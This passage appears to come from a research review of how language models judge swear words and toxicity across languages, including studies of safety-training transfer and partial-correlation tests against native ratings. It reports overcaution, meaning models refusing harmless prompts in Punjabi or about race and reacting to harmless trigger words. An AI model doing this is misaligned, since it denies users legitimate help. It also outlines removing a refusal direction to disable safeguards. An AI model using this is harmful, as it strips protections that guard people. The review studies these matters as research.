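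Schut and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 had safety training in eight languages, including English, French and German but not Dutch, and suggest that vulgar vocabulary may be specific to the language and the model. Missing safety training can't fully explain the pattern, because Mandarin wasn't among the eight languages either, and Llama 3.1 has a lower figure for Mandarin than for French or German.

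The figures fit the argument poorly. In all four models, vulgar words appear least often in English. If safety training in English had suppressed them in a representation that every language shares, Llama 3.1 shouldn't have shown nearly three times as many in Dutch as in English. The crude word in the example was also Dutch, not an English equivalent. But the figures measure only how often vulgar words appear, not which ones a model treats as worse.

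### How training in English affects other languages

The most direct test is to train a model on English examples and see how it then behaves in other languages. Researchers often do the training with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred of two continuations more likely relative to the rejected one.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models in this way on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a harmless one. They tested the models in 17 languages with prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Each model continued every prompt 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective and calculated how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, using a cut-off of 0.5.

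Averaged over the 17 languages, this figure fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The larger models improved less, very likely because the researchers adjusted fewer than 2% of their parameters.

Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in mGPT. A neuron in a language model responds to a particular pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. Using English comments and prompts, they identified 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons as contributing to toxic text. One of them promoted words such as "sex" and "porn" in several languages. Suppressing all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. When the researchers boosted four of them, the model completed the words "I want to" with sexual obscenities in Chinese, French and Spanish.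 Preference training in English had made the 36 neurons less active in every language.

This is strong evidence that languages share a representation of toxicity, at least in a small model from before 2025. Toxicity fell more in languages that aligned more closely with English. The researchers measured alignment by testing whether mGPT's internal representation of a sentence could be used to identify its English translation, and this measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity. Spanish, Dutch, German and French were among the languages that improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least.

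If models carry the English ranking into other languages, the effect should be easiest to find in languages that are close to English and well represented in the training data. Mistakes in Hindi or Korean are more likely to have other causes, such as a recognition gap, where a model doesn't identify a word as offensive because it was trained on less text in that language.

Li and colleagues used Perspective to measure toxicity throughout, and did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell. If a model kept using a local insult that Perspective didn't recognise, the scores would not have shown it.

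Li and colleagues note that earlier studies of training models to refuse harmful requests found much less transfer, even to a widely used language such as Chinese. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* later found a good deal more transfer in experiments on two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers started with versions that other people had altered to stop the models refusing. The alteration finds the average difference between a model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless instructions, then removes that component from the model's calculations.

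Without this component, the models complied with harmful requests in all 12 European languages tested. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 3.0% in the original 70-billion-parameter model to 67.9% in the altered one. Much of what makes the model refuse therefore seems common to all 12 languages.

The researchers then trained the altered models to refuse again. One set of training data had 2,889 examples in English, another had that many in each of the 12 languages, and another left out only the English ones. They tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests per language. These are the shares that got a harmful answer:

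| Training data | 8-billion model, 12-language average | 70-billion model, 12-language average | 70-billion model, English | 70-billion model, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.4% | 67.9% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% | 0.05% | 19.8% |
| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% |

Training on English examples alone removed more than 90% of the harmful answers from both models, but the larger model still answered about a fifth of the harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% of those in Slovak. The researchers conclude that training only in English isn't enough. They also write that the balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but their table shows this only for the larger one, and the smaller model did slightly better with English alone. The balanced set was also 12 times as large, so some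 of its advantage may come from the number of examples rather than the variety of languages.

Models trained on the other 11 languages also learned to refuse in English, so transfer doesn't require training in English. English was still the best single language to train on. After training in English, the smaller model gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests across the 12 languages, compared with 20.8% after training in Latvian.

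Training in English also made the smaller model nearly 40% less likely to answer in the user's language when the request was in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. This side effect would not have shown up in a count of harmful answers.

These results may overstate how much a model can learn from English examples alone. Llama 3.1 had received safety training in eight languages, and some of it may have survived the removal of one component. In that case, the English examples partly revived an ability the model already had. The harmful requests also covered subjects such as robbery, fraud and weapons, but no category was specifically about swearing.

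### Why a general tendency doesn't imply a ranking

Li and colleagues measured how often models produced toxic text, and the refusal study measured how often models answered harmful requests. Neither measured how a model treats one swear word compared with another. The difference is easy to see with the imaginary language from earlier, whose speakers find the anatomical swear word mildest and the insult to someone's mother worst. Suppose that a model uses the milder words more often, and that developers then train it in English to avoid toxic text. These are two possible results, with invented numbers of uses per million words:

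| Word | Before training | After training, if the model avoids all three equally | After training, if the model avoids them by English severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical swear word | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Religious oath | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Insult to someone's mother | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 7 | 7 |

Swearing falls by 90% whether the model avoids all three words equally or avoids them by English severity. If it avoids them equally, it still uses the mildest word most and the worst least, as native speakers would want. If it follows English severity, the anatomical word becomes the rarest and the oath the most common, and only this result would be carry-over. A study that counts toxic passages would report the same success in both cases, because it adds the words together.

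The neurons that Li and colleagues found don't show which is more likely. The neuron that promoted "sex" and "porn" also promoted "sexual" and "lesbian", so it seems to respond to the subject of sex, however rude the word is. A model that suppresses that neuron will probably avoid sexual words of every strength, including inoffensive ones. That could make it too strict about sexual vocabulary compared with religious oaths, which would be an order error. But the model could make that error without any information about how English speakers rank one sexual word against another.

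English training also doesn't erase what a model learned about a word in pretraining. Li and colleagues cite research showing that preference tuning leaves a model able to produce toxic text and only suppresses the neurons that lead to it. That is one way a model could explain *coño* correctly and still avoid writing it. Evidence that models apply the English ranking to other languages would have to come from how they treat individual words, as in the study that asked models to rate the severity of Bangla terms of abuse.

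## Three rival explanations of the same errors

A model that rates *coño* as a grave obscenity and an Italian blasphemy as a harmless exclamation seems to be ranking both by English standards, but the same errors could have other causes. The model may have learned too little about the blasphemy to classify it as offensive. It may rate every sexual word as highly offensive, including mild ones. Or it may have learned roughly how offensive Spaniards and Italians find the words but underestimate how far their views differ from other people's. Correcting for English influence would fix none of these problems.

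### Not knowing the word

The simplest explanation is a recognition gap. A model trained on few examples of a word may not recognize it as offensive, so it will rate the word too mildly or fail to flag it. The problem should be worst in languages with little training text and, within a language, for the most offensive words, which speakers seldom write down.

Studies of smaller languages describe errors of this kind. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) describes a test of whether four models could pick out the toxic comments in a hand-labelled set of 4,500 from YouTube and TikTok, written in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. The models often misread slang, sarcasm and comments that mixed scripts. Three of the four models date from before 2025, so newer ones may do better.

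*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a model that rewrites toxic text politely. In languages with little or moderate training text, the model often failed to identify toxicity when several toxic elements appeared together. In Amharic, an unusually large share of its rewrites made no sense. One likely cause, according to Dan and colleagues, is that splitting text into tokens works badly when people vary a word's spelling or mix scripts.

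But a model that underreacts to a word may still have learned what it means. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined one multilingual model and found that nearly the same direction in its internal representations separates harmful from harmless text in English and in several Indic languages (cosine similarity 0.90). The change that accompanies a refusal happened in later layers, in a direction almost unrelated to the first (similarity of at most 0.10). The model could therefore detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse much more often in one of them. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* similarly reports, for taboos in general, that models often failed to apply those they could identify when asked directly.

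The recognition gap also doesn't easily explain why some models refuse too much in languages they know poorly. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts in South Asian languages, and a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of those in Punjabi. Llama and Qwen models refused roughly 22% to 33% in most languages, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. Perhaps a model refuses as a precaution when it can't understand a prompt. But if ignorance can make a model either too lenient or too strict, the explanation fits almost any error.

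Ignorance of the words is a testable explanation. If it causes the errors, they should mostly disappear for words that the model can explain correctly, and they should have no particular connection to English. In Habib and colleagues' study, models explained 89% of Bangla terms of abuse correctly, against 97% of their English equivalents, so ignorance could account for only some of the errors there. It is even less likely to explain why a model overrates the offensiveness of *coño*, a common word in Spanish, which has a great deal of text, but it is more plausible for a rare insult in Setswana.

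### Reacting to sexual vocabulary

Cue reaction means that a model responds to sexual or anatomical words regardless of how offensive they are in the language. The model's ranking of words by offensiveness then matches neither native speakers' ranking nor English speakers'. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides the best evidence. It measures how much individual English words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

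One experiment used 130 harmful prompts that all eight models answered at least some of the time. Adding one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often even when it could reliably identify the added word as the one that didn't belong.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the effect inside the models:

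1. They paired 24 harm-related words with neutral ones, such as "bomb" with "garden", and added each word to the same 96 prompts.
2. They compared a model's internal numbers for the two words in each pair, just before it began its reply. The average difference gave them a direction.
3. They added this direction to the model's numbers, which made it refuse more often, and subtracted it, which made it refuse less often.
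4. They added 71,583 English words, one at a time, to harmless prompts and measured how far each word moved the numbers in that direction.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for sexual and violent crimes moved Qwen3.5-4B furthest towards refusing. "Bomb" and "gun" had less effect, although they are more obviously connected to physical danger. When the researchers repeated the measurement on prompts that the model almost never refused, the top ten words included "penises" and "antisemitic". Adding these ten words to 20 other harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words.

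English speakers would hardly rank "penises", an anatomical term, or "antisemitic", a word people use to condemn prejudice, among the most offensive words in their language. The model's reactions therefore differ from English speakers' ranking even in English, which is a problem for the carry-over account. The model may be carrying a list of trigger words into other languages rather than that ranking.

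However, refusing a prompt containing a word is different from rating the word as offensive. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have taken a harmless question that ended in a sexual term as a request for sexual content, and it might still have rated the term as mild if asked. The effect of each word also varied between models. The other seven models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

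*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests how a model might learn to react this way. Researchers removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and called the remaining wording "refusal triggers". In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were more similar to these triggers than the harmless requests they accepted. If anatomical words appear often in examples of requests to refuse and seldom in harmless examples, a model could learn to refuse requests because they contain those words.

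Zhang and colleagues tested only English prompts and words. They suggest measuring a separate table of words for each language, which would show whether the reaction also occurs in other languages. Li and colleagues found a neuron that promoted sexual words in several languages, which is a reason to think it might. But *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of those refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused nothing in either language. If GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words, that reaction wouldn't make it overrate how offensive *coño* is.

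Cue reaction and carry-over are easy to confuse because many of the strongest English swear words are sexual. Models gave the maximum severity of 5 to a Bangla anatomical idiom that Habib and colleagues' native raters scored 1. This fits cue reaction, but it would also fit carry-over if the closest English phrase is crude. Clinical terms distinguish the two better. A model that reacts to anatomy should overrate the Spanish medical word for the female genitals as well as *coño*, whereas one that applies the English ranking should rate the medical word as mild if asked about offensiveness, because English speakers consider "vagina" more taboo than offensive.

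### Learning local norms from local text

The most favourable explanation for the models is local learning. Even a mainly English training mix contains plenty of Spanish, including Spaniards using *coño* with their friends, and dictionaries and forum threads that explain how strong the word is. If this explanation is right, a model should rank Spanish words by offensiveness roughly correctly, but underestimate how much Spanish speakers' judgements differ from everyone else's.

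Much of the relevant evidence concerns morals and manners. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four now-outdated models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1, a questionnaire of 36 moral statements in eight languages, 100 times per language. The models rated how well each statement described them, and Aksoy averaged the answers for six areas of morality, such as care, loyalty and purity. The scores varied with the language, the model and the combination of the two, so Aksoy rejected the idea that the models simply imposed English norms.

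Variation in the answers across languages doesn't by itself show that the models had learned local norms, because a clumsy translation or poor command of a language could also change the answers. The differences between English and most other languages were also small, as one would expect if English considerably influenced the answers. Aksoy compared the models with human answers in six of the languages and found that the models matched people most consistently in English and deviated more in Arabic and Japanese.

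Newer models show the same advantage for English. In a study since revised to include 2026 models, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, native speakers of each language had supplied the judgments, so the models didn't have to match English speakers' opinions. The scores below are weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

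| Language | Match with native speakers' judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models did not always score best in English. On a test that Chinese researchers wrote and Chinese people labelled, they scored best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

These scores are evidence against a strong version of local learning, since a model that had absorbed Hindi speakers' morals ought to score higher than 0.32. But they don't show that the models answered the Hindi questions as an English speaker would. A model that understands Hindi poorly will also make more mistakes, and an accuracy score doesn't show what caused them.

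To examine where the models' moral reasoning might come from, Farid and colleagues also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a mainly English model, for phrases that matched its answers. Among the matching documents with a web address, 97% of those for English answers were in English, 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. In every language except Hindi, however, another model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its decisions mostly with utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences.

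A model can therefore draw on Spanish text without reasoning in a distinctively Spanish way. But the search is weak evidence about causes, because a Spanish phrase will naturally match Spanish documents, and Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove a document influenced the answer.

### Everyday norms, including swearing

The study closest to the topic of swearing is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating in each society.

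"Curse or swear" is one of the 15 behaviours. The models had to estimate, for example, how people in a given country would judge someone for swearing at a party or in a restaurant. They did not rate individual swear words, so the results show how well the models estimate attitudes to swearing in general, but do not directly show how they would rank *coño*.

Across all 150 combinations, the models estimated the differences between societies at 43% to 49% of their measured size. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on behaviour that people consider vulgar. GPT-5's three highest correlations were for kissing (0.62), flirting (0.58) and swearing (0.42), while its correlation for talking was 0.07. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity,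 which would give models more to learn from. If so, models are relatively likely to have learned local norms about swearing.

The flattening affected only the differences between societies. Within each society, the models' estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average, and the models exaggerated the gap between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They also made a level error, rating behaviour an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than people did on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

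The high correlations within societies can make models seem to know more about local norms than they do. People nearly everywhere disapprove of some of the same behaviour, so a model could give identical answers for every country and still do well. Similarly, a model could rank Spanish words fairly accurately by putting slurs near the top and ordinary insults near the bottom, without knowing anything specific about Spain.

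The survey's participants answered in local languages, while most of the prompts to the models were in English. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test in the local language for 16 societies and 30 of the combinations:

| Model | Estimated differences as a share of measured ones: English prompts | Local-language prompts | Correlation across societies: English prompts | Local-language prompts |
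|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The models' estimated differences were too small, and prompting in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of that shortfall. This didn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate. Claude's varied twice as much, but their correlation with the survey hardly rose. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, using each country's own language made the estimated differences more accurate in only two of the four models.

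Language is also a poor guide when several countries share it. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the differences between their answers, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English. A model might have the same difficulty with Spain and Chile, which differ in how offensive speakers find a slur for gay men.

Finally, Eriksson and colleagues asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to default to their own estimates of American norms. A researcher who asks how offensive a word is, without saying to whom, may therefore get a rating influenced by those estimates, even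 from a model that has some information about local norms.

The human ratings came from samples that weren't nationally representative, and about 70% of the participants were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its accuracy barely improved, so the mix of participants probably doesn't explain the poor results.

### How flattening can change the order

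Halving the differences between societies might seem harmless, since every country would stay on the right side of the average. It can still change the order of words within one language. In the imaginary language from earlier, speakers rate the anatomical swear word 2 and the religious oath 4. Suppose that the averages across all languages are 5 for the anatomical word and 3 for the oath. A model that has learned only half of each local difference will rate both words 3.5:

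- Anatomical swear word: 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 3.5
- Religious oath: 3 + ½ × (4 − 3) = 3.5

The model has moved both ratings in the right direction, but it no longer rates either word as worse. If it had learned only 40% of each difference, it would rate the anatomical word 3.8 and the oath 3.4, which reverses the native order. In this example, the average ranks the words in the same order as English does, so the result would look like carry-over from English even though the model gave English no special weight. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs words whose English rating is far from the average of other languages.

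### What each account predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. It might miss a rare Serbian insult because it hasn't learned the word, overrate the offensiveness of a Spanish word because it names a body part, and estimate fairly accurately how offensive Italians find blasphemy.

If a model rates a harsh local word too mildly, that is weak evidence for carry-over, because it is also consistent with all the other explanations. Rating a mild word much too harshly is stronger evidence, provided that the word isn't sexual and the model doesn't rate the whole language too harshly. In the table, "too harsh" and "too mild" are relative to the language's other words, so an error in the language's overall level doesn't count.

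| Account | Mild local word with a harsh English equivalent | Harsh local word with a mild English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Too harsh, in line with the English ranking | Too mild, in line with the English ranking |
| Recognition gap | Mild, and so correct by luck, if the model doesn't know the word | Too mild, especially in languages with little training text |
| Cue reaction | Too harsh if the word is sexual or anatomical, otherwise not | Harsh if the word is sexual or anatomical, otherwise too mild |
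| Local learning | Roughly right, or somewhat too harsh | Roughly right, or somewhat too mild |

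## Testing for an English ranking against native speakers' ratings

Native and English rankings overlap, so even a model that had learned Spanish speakers' opinions perfectly would produce a ranking similar to the English one. Evidence that a model applies English standards has to come from its errors, where its ratings differ from native speakers' ratings. The test is whether the model's ratings still correlate with English ratings after controlling for native ratings.

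### Measuring the pull towards English

Researchers can answer this with two standard statistics. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same words. For each word, take the difference d between its ranks in the two lists, square it, and add up the squares for all n words:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula uses only ranks, so level errors don't change the result unless they create ties at the end of the scale.

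The second statistic is the partial correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree once a third has been taken into account. Let m be the model's ranking, h the native ranking and e the English-equivalent ranking, and let r_mh be the correlation between m and h, and so on:

r(m,e|h) = (r_me − r_mh × r_he) / √((1 − r_mh²) × (1 − r_he²))

The product r_mh × r_he is the agreement expected between the model's ranking and the English ranking just because both resemble the native ranking. The formula subtracts this product and rescales the remainder to run from −1 to 1.

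Here are six invented words, ranked from 1 (mildest) to 6 (worst), and two invented models:

| Word | Native speakers | English equivalents | Leaning model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The leaning model's ranks differ from the native ones by 2, 0, −2, 2, −1 and −1. The squares add up to 14, so its correlation with native speakers is 1 − 84/210 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the leaning model and English, and 0.66 for English and native speakers. The partial correlation with English is then:

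(0.943 − 0.600 × 0.657) / √((1 − 0.360) × (1 − 0.432)) = 0.549 / 0.603 = 0.91

Swapping the roles of h and e in the formula gives the leaning model's correlation with native speakers when English is held fixed. The results for both models are:

| | Leaning model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with native speakers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with English | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Partial correlation with English, native ranking fixed | 0.91 | 0.06 |
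| Partial correlation with native speakers, English ranking fixed | −0.08 | 0.47 |

Both models agree with native speakers equally well, so that figure alone would make them look equally good. But the leaning model's agreement comes entirely from the overlap between the native and English rankings. It misplaces five of the six words, each time toward the word's English rank. The scattered model's mistakes are almost unrelated to the English ranking.

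The leaning model also doesn't copy English exactly, because it ranks words B and C in the opposite order. Aksoy found differences between models' moral judgments in English and in other languages, which is evidence against exact copying, but a model can differ from the English ranking and still lean heavily towards it.

Six words are far too few for a real test. With 100 words, a partial correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47, which excludes zero. With 30 words, the interval for the same correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the model might not be following English at all.

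### Ruling out other causes

Noise in the human ratings can make a model seem to rely on English standards when it doesn't, because English ratings can contain information about Spanish speakers' opinions that a noisy survey misses. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.9 with Spanish speakers' real opinions, its errors are unrelated to English, and those real opinions correlate at 0.6 with English ratings. With a perfect survey of Spanish speakers, the partial correlation between the model's ratings and the English ones, controlling for the survey, would be zero. But if a fifth of the variation in the survey's ratings is noise, the model's correlation with the survey falls to 0.80 and the survey's correlation with English falls to 0.54. The partial correlation is then about 0.22, which would pass the usual test of statistical significance with 100 words.

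One remedy is to estimate how noisy each set of ratings is and correct the correlations before calculating the partial correlation. Eriksson and colleagues made this kind of correction in their study of everyday norms, where about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey averages was noise. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the models' average correlations with the survey from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40. In the Spanish example, the correction restores the correlations to 0.9 and 0.6, and the partial correlation falls to zero.

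A researcher could also estimate the noise without a formula, using the two random halves into which Sulpizio and colleagues split each group of raters. The researcher would treat one half of the Spanish raters, for example, as if it were a model, and calculate the partial correlation between its ratings and the English ratings, controlling for the other half's ratings. Spanish raters aren't following an English ranking, so any positive result would reflect noise. A model's partial correlation would have to be clearly higher before anyone could say that its errors follow the English ranking.

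A model's own answers are noisy too. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the average of five answers from Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.94 (1 would mean no noise), but GPT-5.4's was only 0.59. *Machine individuality* found that the average of five answers generated with some randomness matched human ratings better than a single answer with the randomness turned off. The gain was small, about 0.03 in the correlation, but it appeared for all ten models and all 14 kinds of rating.

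Researchers also need to check separately whether the model knows the words. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), a study of how models judge unconventional spellings, reports that all the models could usually give the standard spelling of each variant when asked. The researchers also ran the experiment with invented words in place of the variants, to see whether the ratings simply reflected unfamiliarity. For taboo words, a researcher could ask the model to explain each word, discard those it gets wrong, and repeat the test on the rest. Ratings of invented Serbian words would show what the model guesses when it doesn't know a word.

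The choice of English equivalents matters more than any of these checks. *Coño* has a literal equivalent, the c-word, and a functional one, which in many situations is "damn". Translators who choose functional equivalents look for English words of similar force, so their English ranking will resemble the native speakers' ranking regardless of the model's ratings. To test whether models judge a word by its literal meaning, translators should match words by meaning without seeing any offensiveness ratings. The test is still worth running with both kinds of equivalent, because a model whose ratings match only the functional ranking is probably just rating the Spanish words correctly.

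Leaving out words with no usable English equivalent, such as the Dutch compounds built on disease names, makes the native and English rankings look more alike than they are, because these words are often what distinguishes the language. A researcher could instead ask English speakers to rate literal translations of these words.

The English ranking depends on which English speakers supplied the ratings, so a researcher should run the test separately against each of Sulpizio and colleagues' five English-speaking samples. If a model's Spanish errors follow American ratings but not British or Australian ones, they may come from American opinion in particular, or from a few words that Americans rate unusually. All the ratings must also measure the same property, either offensiveness or tabooness.

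Even a clear partial correlation with English does not rule out two of the rival explanations. One is cue reaction, which a researcher can control for by adding a variable for whether each word is sexual or anatomical, since the formula can be extended to hold several variables fixed at once.

The model may instead pull every language towards a common average. To check, the researcher can rank the Spanish words by the offensiveness of their closest equivalents in other languages, such as Finnish or Thai, rather than English. If the model's errors follow those rankings as closely as they follow the English one, English has no special role.

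### Collecting the ratings

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend asking a model to rate each word in a separate query, because its rating of one word can depend on the words before it. They also noticed that a model rating a list sometimes skips a word, such as a taboo word, and carries on with the next. If a program then matches ratings to words by position, every later word gets the wrong rating, and the resulting ranking errors would have nothing to do with how the model judges the words.

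A scale of 1 to 5 also produces many ties, particularly when a model finds most of the list highly offensive. Conde and colleagues suggest averaging the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, if the developer makes those probabilities available. A model that gives a 10% chance to 3, a 50% chance to 4 and a 40% chance to 5 would get a score of 4.3 instead of 4. For comparisons with Sulpizio and colleagues' ratings, researchers could instead show the model the same kind of six-word sets that the human raters saw and ask for the most and least offensive words.

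Researchers would need to choose the language of the question. Conde and colleagues have sometimes obtained better ratings of words in other languages by asking in English, perhaps because the model understands the instructions better. But in a test for English influence, an English question could push the ratings towards English standards. Asking in both languages would show how much of the effect comes from the language of the question.

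Finally, the test could miss carry-over from English if a model has already seen the ratings. Sulpizio and colleagues' word lists and ratings are public, so recent models may have trained on them. A model that had memorized the Italian ratings would seem to know Italian norms very well but could still apply English standards to an Italian insult that isn't on the list. Conde and colleagues advise collecting some new human ratings for this reason. Native speakers could rate a few dozen recent taboo expressions, which would be enough to show whether a model does much worse on words with no published rating.

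### The Bangla rating experiment

No published study appears to have run this test, or to have had language models rate any published list of taboo words with human norms, such as Sulpizio and colleagues' list. Habib and colleagues came closest with their study of Bangla terms of abuse, for which they collected their own human ratings.

They assembled 100 expressions, including anatomical and sexual insults, slurs about religion, caste and class, and insults several clauses long. Five native speakers rated each expression from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. Reported agreement between the raters was high, at 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But with only five raters, changing one rating by one point moves an expression's average by 0.2, which could easily change the rank of an expression near the middle.

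Five models then rated the same expressions. Most were smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' models, and one, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024. The instructions described the model as an expert in Bangla language and culture. The question, written in Bangla, was whether a Bangla speaker would find the word offensive, and the model could reply only with a rating and a true-or-false verdict. Specifying a Bangla speaker reduces the risk that the models defaulted to American norms.

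| Model | Expressions rated | Native speakers' average | Model's average | Rank correlation | Typical error left after correcting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 3.00 | 4.14 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 3.00 | 3.96 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 100 | 3.00 | 3.45 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 0.19 | 1.8 |

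Across all the ratings the models gave, the models' average was 3.88 and the native speakers' was 2.99, with a rank correlation of about 0.60. The models' ratings were therefore clearly too high on average. Some of the gap could come from the question, because the models had to estimate how Bangla speakers in general would react, while the five raters may have reported their own feelings.

The last column, calculated from Habib and colleagues' figures, shows how far off a model's ratings would typically be if a researcher subtracted its average error from every one. They would still be off by more than a point on a scale four points wide. Of the four models that rated everything, Qwen3.7 Flash had the smallest level error but the largest remaining errors.

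The low correlation of 0.19 for gpt-oss-120b is based on only 22 of the 100 expressions, so chance alone could account for much of the difference from the other models. The model returned nothing for the other 78, which Habib and colleagues count as refusals. Those 78 had an average human rating of about 3.08, compared with 2.73 for the ones it answered, so the empty replies weren't limited to the most offensive expressions. Empty replies can also have a technical cause. When Eriksson and colleagues questioned GPT-5 about everyday norms, they counted 195 written refusals separately from 84 empty replies, most of which were failed requests.

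Habib and colleagues also list the expressions on which people and models differed most:

| Expression (by gloss or type) | Native speakers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A vulgar anatomical idiom | 1.0 | 5.00 |
| "Go trip and fall" | 1.0 | 4.50 |
| "Uncivilized barbarian" | 1.0 | 4.25 |
| A graphic threat involving scatological humiliation | 5.0 | 3.20 |
| A graphic anatomical threat | 5.0 | 3.00 |

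Two of the five models didn't classify the scatological threat as offensive. None of the five classified the words meaning "nosy" and "infertile" as offensive, or a word for "disabled" that is used as an insult. These words have innocent uses, and the models received them without context.

Habib and colleagues attribute the models' harshness to safety training based on Western, English-centred ideas of hate speech. But most of their examples don't seem to fit an English ranking. English speakers would hardly object to "go trip and fall", and most would probably consider "uncivilized barbarian" rude at worst, so a model applying English standards should have rated both as mild. It should also have rated the graphic threats as severe, since these would presumably shock English speakers too. Only the anatomical idiom fits carry-over, and cue reaction explains it equally well.

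These examples show how large the errors can be, but they are weak evidence about the cause because Habib and colleagues picked them for their size. A model can only overrate an expression that people rate 1, and can only underrate one that they rate 5. The four models that rated every expression gave an average of about 3.9, so a score of 4.25 for "uncivilized barbarian" is only slightly above average. It may reflect a general tendency to rate anything on such a list as offensive, rather than anything specific to that insult.

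### What the matched pairs can show

In a separate experiment, Habib and colleagues paired 53 of the Bangla expressions with English ones. They told each model that a 21-year-old student had been called the word and wanted to know what it meant. The models explained the Bangla terms correctly less often than the English ones, but they repeated the offensive term in 246 of 265 answers in each language.

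The gap in understanding was widest for gpt-oss-120b, which correctly explained 79% of the Bangla terms and 96% of the English ones. The gap was concentrated in idioms. Only one of the five models understood a Bangla taunt about small genitals, while all five understood its English counterpart. An idiom read literally can seem harmless or obscene, so misunderstanding could make severity ratings much too low or much too high. Recalculating the rank correlations using only the expressions each model explained correctly would show how much of the disagreement came from misunderstanding, but Habib and colleagues didn't publish that comparison.

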